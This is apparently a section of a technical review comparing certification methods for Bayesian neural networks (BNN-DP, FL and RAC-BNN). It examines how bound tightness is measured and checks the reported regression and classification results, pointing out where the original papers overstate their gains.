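Three measures compare a bound directly with the function it encloses: the largest gap, the area between the two, and the average gap under the distribution of the function's input. On an unbounded set, these can differ greatly. In the earlier example, V(z) = 0.399√(1 + z²) for z ≥ 0, the lowest affine upper bound is 0.399z + 0.399. The gap is zero at z = 0 and approaches 0.399 as z grows, so the largest gap is 0.399 but the area is infinite. If z is the ReLU activation of a standard Gaussian, the average gap is 0.088.

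The area is finite only if the gap vanishes quickly enough in every unbounded direction. For example, the area between ReLU and the soft ReLU g(x, 1) over the whole real line is exactly 1/2. But Rossi and colleagues get their upper bound by raising the lower one by a constant, so the area between their two bounds is infinite for any number of segments, even though the largest gap shrinks toward zero as segments are added.

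The average gap is finite for any affine bounds on V if z has a finite mean. But the distribution of z depends on the network's input x, so a bound can be tight on average at one input and loose at another.

The other measures apply to a method's final result. The width of the output range is the highest value of the final upper bound over T minus the lowest value of the final lower bound over T. It is finite whenever the method gives finite bounds, but it includes the prediction's own variation over T. If the mean prediction is 2x and T is [0.99, 1.01], exact bounds give a width of 0.04, and loose bounds on a constant prediction can give the same width. BNN-DP could separate the two cases, because its final bounds are functions of x and the gap between them at a single x excludes this variation. Adams and colleagues report only the overall width, which they call γ-robustness.

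For classifiers, Adams and colleagues report the certified radius, the largest ε for which the method proves that the predicted class stays the same when every input coordinate changes by up to ε. A small radius may mean that the bounds are loose or that a small change to the input really does change the prediction. An attack like the one Berrada and colleagues used can help distinguish these cases, but Adams and colleagues do not report one.

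Radii from different papers are hard to compare because the networks differ. With a cut-off at three standard deviations, Berrada and colleagues' FL certified 77.2% of images at ε = 0.025 on an MNIST network with one layer of 128 neurons, so its average radius was at least 0.019. Adams and colleagues ran FL with the same cut-off on a network of the same size and got an average radius of 0.0131. Even BNN-DP's average on that network, 0.0145, was below 0.019.

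Finally, one can draw many sets of weights, average the outputs at an input x, and measure how far the bounds are from that average. For a softmax score, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the average of 10,000 draws is within 0.014 of the true mean. An unbounded output has no such guarantee, because the draws may miss rare large values. In the earlier example where the output is 10,000·ReLU(w − 3), the mean is 3.8, but there is an 87% chance that 100 draws all give zero.

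Sampling at several inputs in T also gives a range of predictions. Apart from sampling error, this range is no wider than the true one, so subtracting it from the certified width can overstate the slack but not understate it.

| Measure | Finite when hidden values are unbounded? | What else it depends on | Separates loose bounds from a fragile network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | Sometimes | Nothing | Yes |
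| Area between the bounds | Rarely | Nothing | Yes |
| Average gap | Yes, if the mean is finite | The input x | Yes |
| Width of the output range | Yes, if the final bounds are finite | The set T and the units of the output | No |
| Certified radius | Yes | How close the network is to changing its prediction | No |
| Distance to a sampling estimate | Yes, if the mean is finite | The number of draws and the inputs tried | Yes, up to sampling error |

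Researchers can sometimes prove that one method is tighter than another. Batten and colleagues prove that, for the same sampled weights, their growing boxes give a higher certified probability of safety than fixed boxes. Adams and colleagues prove no such relation between BNN-DP and FL, so the evidence that BNN-DP is tighter comes from experiments.

### Regression

Adams and colleagues trained their networks with two forms of Gaussian variational inference and ran the tests on an eight-core processor. Their first test used networks trained on noisy samples of a one-dimensional sine function. They plotted BNN-DP's affine bounds, which follow the mean prediction closely, but gave numbers only for FL:

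| Network | FL, 1 standard deviation | FL, 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 2,048 neurons | [−1.68, 0.59] | [−7.07, 9.31] |
| Two hidden layers of 64 neurons | [0.23, 0.71] | [−0.65, 1.54] |

A sine function stays between −1 and 1, so an interval from −7.07 to 9.31 doesn't narrow down its value. Adams and colleagues attribute the wider intervals for the first network to its larger posterior variance. That network also has 32 times as many neurons in its hidden layer, and FL allows for the worst combination of weights in each layer. The test can't show which difference matters more.

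The main regression tests used a two-dimensional version of the sine task and Kin8nm, a data set on the motion of a robot arm with eight links. The next table gives the width of the certified range, averaged over 100 test points, where smaller is better. FL's weights are truncated at five standard deviations.

| Hidden layers | ε | Neurons per layer | Sine: BNN-DP | Sine: FL | Kin8nm: BNN-DP | Kin8nm: FL |
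|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 64 | 0.041 | 1.8 | 0.044 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.040 | 3.0 | 0.040 | 45.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 512 | 0.039 | 6.4 | 0.041 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 64 | 0.109 | 718 | 0.070 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 128 | 0.239 | 112 | 0.240 | 1,460 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.376 | 599 | 0.968 | 9,421 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 64 | 0.477 | 699 | 0.348 | 12,639 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 128 | 0.629 | 11,214 | 0.964 | 433,149 |
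| 3 | 0.0005 | 256 | 14.2 | 275,408 | 69.5 | 3,441,471 |

FL's ranges are between 16 and about 450,000 times as wide as BNN-DP's. The two methods took about equally long on the sine task, at 8.0 seconds for BNN-DP and 7.8 for FL. On Kin8nm, BNN-DP was slower, at 13.2 seconds against 7.5. (One web copy of the paper swaps the captions of the regression and classification results, which makes both easy to misread.)

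BNN-DP's ranges widen with depth even though ε shrinks from 0.01 for one hidden layer to 0.0005 for three, so the raw widths understate how much the bounds loosen. Dividing each width by 2ε, the side length of the input box, gives the slope the mean prediction would need to vary by the full width across the box. With several inputs, this is the sum of the absolute slopes along each input.

| Hidden layers | Sine, 64 neurons | Sine, 256 neurons | Kin8nm, 64 neurons | Kin8nm, 256 neurons |
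|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 55 | 188 | 35 | 484 |
| 3 | 477 | 14,180 | 348 | 69,488 |

A slope of about 2 is plausible, so the bounds for one hidden layer may have very little slack. This fits the earlier result that the mean prediction of such a network has an explicit formula. For the largest Kin8nm network, the slope would have to be about 70,000 to account for the width of 69.5. Another network trained on the same data has an average slope of at most about 2, so almost all of that width must be slack unless the deeper network is tens of thousands of times steeper.

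Adams and colleagues attribute the widening in networks with two hidden layers to the partition of the hidden values. They also observe that BNN-DP's lead over FL grows with network size, and conclude that BNN-DP scales better. It does scale better than FL, but its ranges also widen as networks grow, only more slowly than FL's.

The form of FL's bounds alone doesn't easily explain some of its results, either. For the Kin8nm networks with three hidden layers, FL's range widened when the cut-off moved from five standard deviations to three, which should have made its task easier. The range grew from about 12,600 to 59,300 with 64 neurons per layer, and from 3.4 million to 21.9 million with 256. With linear multipliers, which Berrada and colleagues used for Bayesian networks, tighter limits can't loosen the bound if the multipliers stay the same. The search for multipliers therefore probably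 stopped far from the best ones in at least some of these cases. A better search might have narrowed FL's ranges, but we can't tell from the paper by how much.

FL's widths also vary irregularly with network size. On the sine task with two hidden layers, they fall from 718 to 112 and then rise to 599 as the layers grow. The paper gives averages without a measure of spread, so a few difficult test points or differences between the trained networks could be responsible.

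### Classification

For classifiers, a larger certified radius is better. The table gives averages over 100 test images, again with FL's cut-off at five standard deviations.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | MNIST: BNN-DP | MNIST: FL | Fashion MNIST: BNN-DP | Fashion MNIST: FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.0128 | 0.0077 |
| 1 | 128 | 0.0145 | 0.0091 | 0.0065 | 0.0041 |
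| 1 | 256 | 0.0137 | 0.0082 | 0.0081 | 0.0043 |
| 1 | 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.0073 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 | 0.0024 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.0062 | 0.0028 | 0.0021 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |

On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, BNN-DP's radii are 17% to 150% larger than FL's. With FL's cut-off at three standard deviations, BNN-DP's lead is smaller, and it disappears for the last Fashion MNIST network. BNN-DP was also much faster, taking 15 seconds against FL's 859 on MNIST and 22 against 768 on Fashion MNIST. FL is slow on classifiers because it optimizes over the softmax function directly, while BNN-DP bounds the softmax scores with constants.

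Many of these radii are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual 256-level gray scale is 0.0039, and a certificate with a radius below one step covers no other image stored at that precision. BNN-DP's average radius exceeds one step for all the networks with one hidden layer, four of the six with two, and none with three.

FL certified larger radii on all four convolutional networks:

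| Network | BNN-DP | FL, 5 standard deviations | FL, 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, 1 convolutional layer | 0.00065 | 0.00112 | 0.00122 |
| Fashion MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 0.00061 | 0.00109 | 0.00117 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 0.00007 | 0.00009 | 0.00010 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.00019 | 0.00021 |

At five standard deviations, FL's radii are 29% to 79% larger than BNN-DP's, though Adams and colleagues describe them as "slightly larger". This difference is comparable to many of BNN-DP's gains on the other classifiers. BNN-DP took 3.7 seconds on Fashion MNIST and 1.8 on CIFAR-10, compared with 546 and 251 for FL.

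The paper attributes FL's advantage to the part of the posterior that truncation discards, which grows with the number of weights. That explanation is weak when the posterior is truncated at five standard deviations, because the truncated distribution still holds 95% to 99% of the probability. This range assumes that the convolutions use no padding or pooling, which gives these networks between about 16,000 and 81,000 Gaussian weights, all in the fully connected layers.

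The dropout in the convolutional layers may matter more. In the CIFAR-10 networks, only the output layer has Gaussian weights, so BNN-DP's exact averaging of ReLUs never applies.

The results are also less dramatic than the paper's summary of them. Its introduction gives an average improvement of 93% on Fashion MNIST and a speed advantage of about three orders of magnitude, but in the table above the average improvement is 78% and BNN-DP is about 35 times faster. The abstract mentions gains of up to four orders of magnitude in both tightness and speed. The regression results exceed this for tightness, but the largest speed advantage in the reported averages is about 150-fold, on convolutional networks where FL had the larger radii.

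### Is the comparison with FL fair?

FL's bounds are looser than BNN-DP's in every regression test, even though truncation gives FL the easier task of bounding the average over only part of the distribution, so truncation doesn't explain BNN-DP's lead. At five standard deviations, the truncated distribution holds at least 92% of the probability for every regression network and at least 79% for every fully connected classifier, so the five-deviation results are the better ones to use.

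The gap between the two methods is hard to attribute to one cause because they differ in several ways. BNN-DP averages exactly and uses boxes for whole pre-activations, while FL relies on a numerical search. Each of these differences could account for much of the gap.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of using several affine pieces instead of one. In regression with one hidden layer, BNN-DP doesn't partition the hidden values at all, so its lead there, by factors of 16 to more than 1,000, doesn't come from piecewise bounds. In classification, the printed algorithm uses constants on each cell, so those results apply to piecewise-constant bounds. Only the experiments on regression networks with two or three hidden layers use sloping bounds on several cells, and there Adams and colleagues compare BNN-DP with FL, not with a single affine bound.

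A direct test would be to run BNN-DP with one cell per hidden layer, then two, then more, keeping everything else the same. The outcome isn't obvious, because in the three small examples calculated earlier, whether two cells beat one depended on the formula for the outer cell.

### Later comparisons

Only one later paper appears to have rerun BNN-DP. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares BNN-DP with RAC-BNN, the sampling method it proposes. RAC-BNN draws inputs and weights at random, averages a score computed from the outputs, and adds a margin of error H on each side of the average. In regression, the score measures how far the output is from the correct value. In classification, it is the highest softmax score of any wrong class minus that of the correct class.

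| Task | BNN-DP: width | BNN-DP: seconds | RAC-BNN: width | RAC-BNN: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional sine | 0.065 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Kin8nm | 0.137 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 1.572 | 25.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that RAC-BNN gives tighter bounds on the more complex tasks. But the width of its bounds is always 2H, where the user chooses H and the method then computes how many samples it needs. The width therefore reflects the user's choice, not how well the method follows the network. On MNIST, for example, H = 0.05 gives a width of 0.1 and requires 9,835 samples.

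RAC-BNN bounds an average over random inputs, while BNN-DP's bounds hold for every input in T. If the prediction fails on one input in a thousand, the average hardly changes, but BNN-DP's bounds must cover the failure. RAC-BNN's sampling guarantee also holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and assumes independent samples. The paper's notation suggests that every sampled input is paired with every sampled set of weights, in which case the outputs aren't independent.

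The comparison provides some new evidence about how tight BNN-DP's bounds are. In the sine task, Zhang and colleagues perturb the input by up to 0.01 around π/2, where the sine function peaks and changes by only 0.00005. If they tested BNN-DP on the same inputs, its width of 0.065 would be almost all slack, unless the network's mean prediction is much steeper than the function it learned. To account for the whole width, the prediction would need a slope of 3.25, more than three times the sine function's steepest slope.

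The MNIST result is harder to interpret. The score lies between −1 and 1, so BNN-DP's width of 1.572 is close to the trivial limit of 2. RAC-BNN's average under random noise of up to 0.1 is −0.999, which means the network is almost always confident and correct. If BNN-DP was tested with perturbations of the same size, they were more than six times the largest average radius that Adams and colleagues certified on MNIST. At that size, the wide range could come from loose bounds or from rare adversarial inputs that random sampling doesn't find. Only an attack could help to decide which.

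Zhang and colleagues also bound the average score over the worst part of the distribution, which BNN-DP can't do. On Fashion MNIST with noise of up to 0.1, the estimated average score is −0.19, so the network is right on average. Over the worst quarter of draws, however, the average is 0.89, so the network is confidently wrong there, which even perfectly tight bounds on the mean prediction wouldn't show.

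The unbounded output is a problem for the sampling method too. Its error formula requires bounded outputs, which a regression network with Gaussian weights doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues suggest mapping the outputs to a bounded set, but this changes the quantity being estimated, much as truncation does. For Kin8nm, their formula gives 17,648 samples for H = 0.1 at 95% confidence, which corresponds to an output range about 5.4 wide. Draws outside that range have positive probability, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. In the abstract of the version accepted for a conference in 2025, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their approximation of the output set "probabilistically sound" instead of "sound".

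In their discussion of related work, Wicker and colleagues describe BNN-DP as more precise than methods that partition the weights, because it propagates bounds through the hidden values instead. They also note that it applies only to the mean prediction, and that it is unclear how to extend it to the probability that a sampled network is safe.
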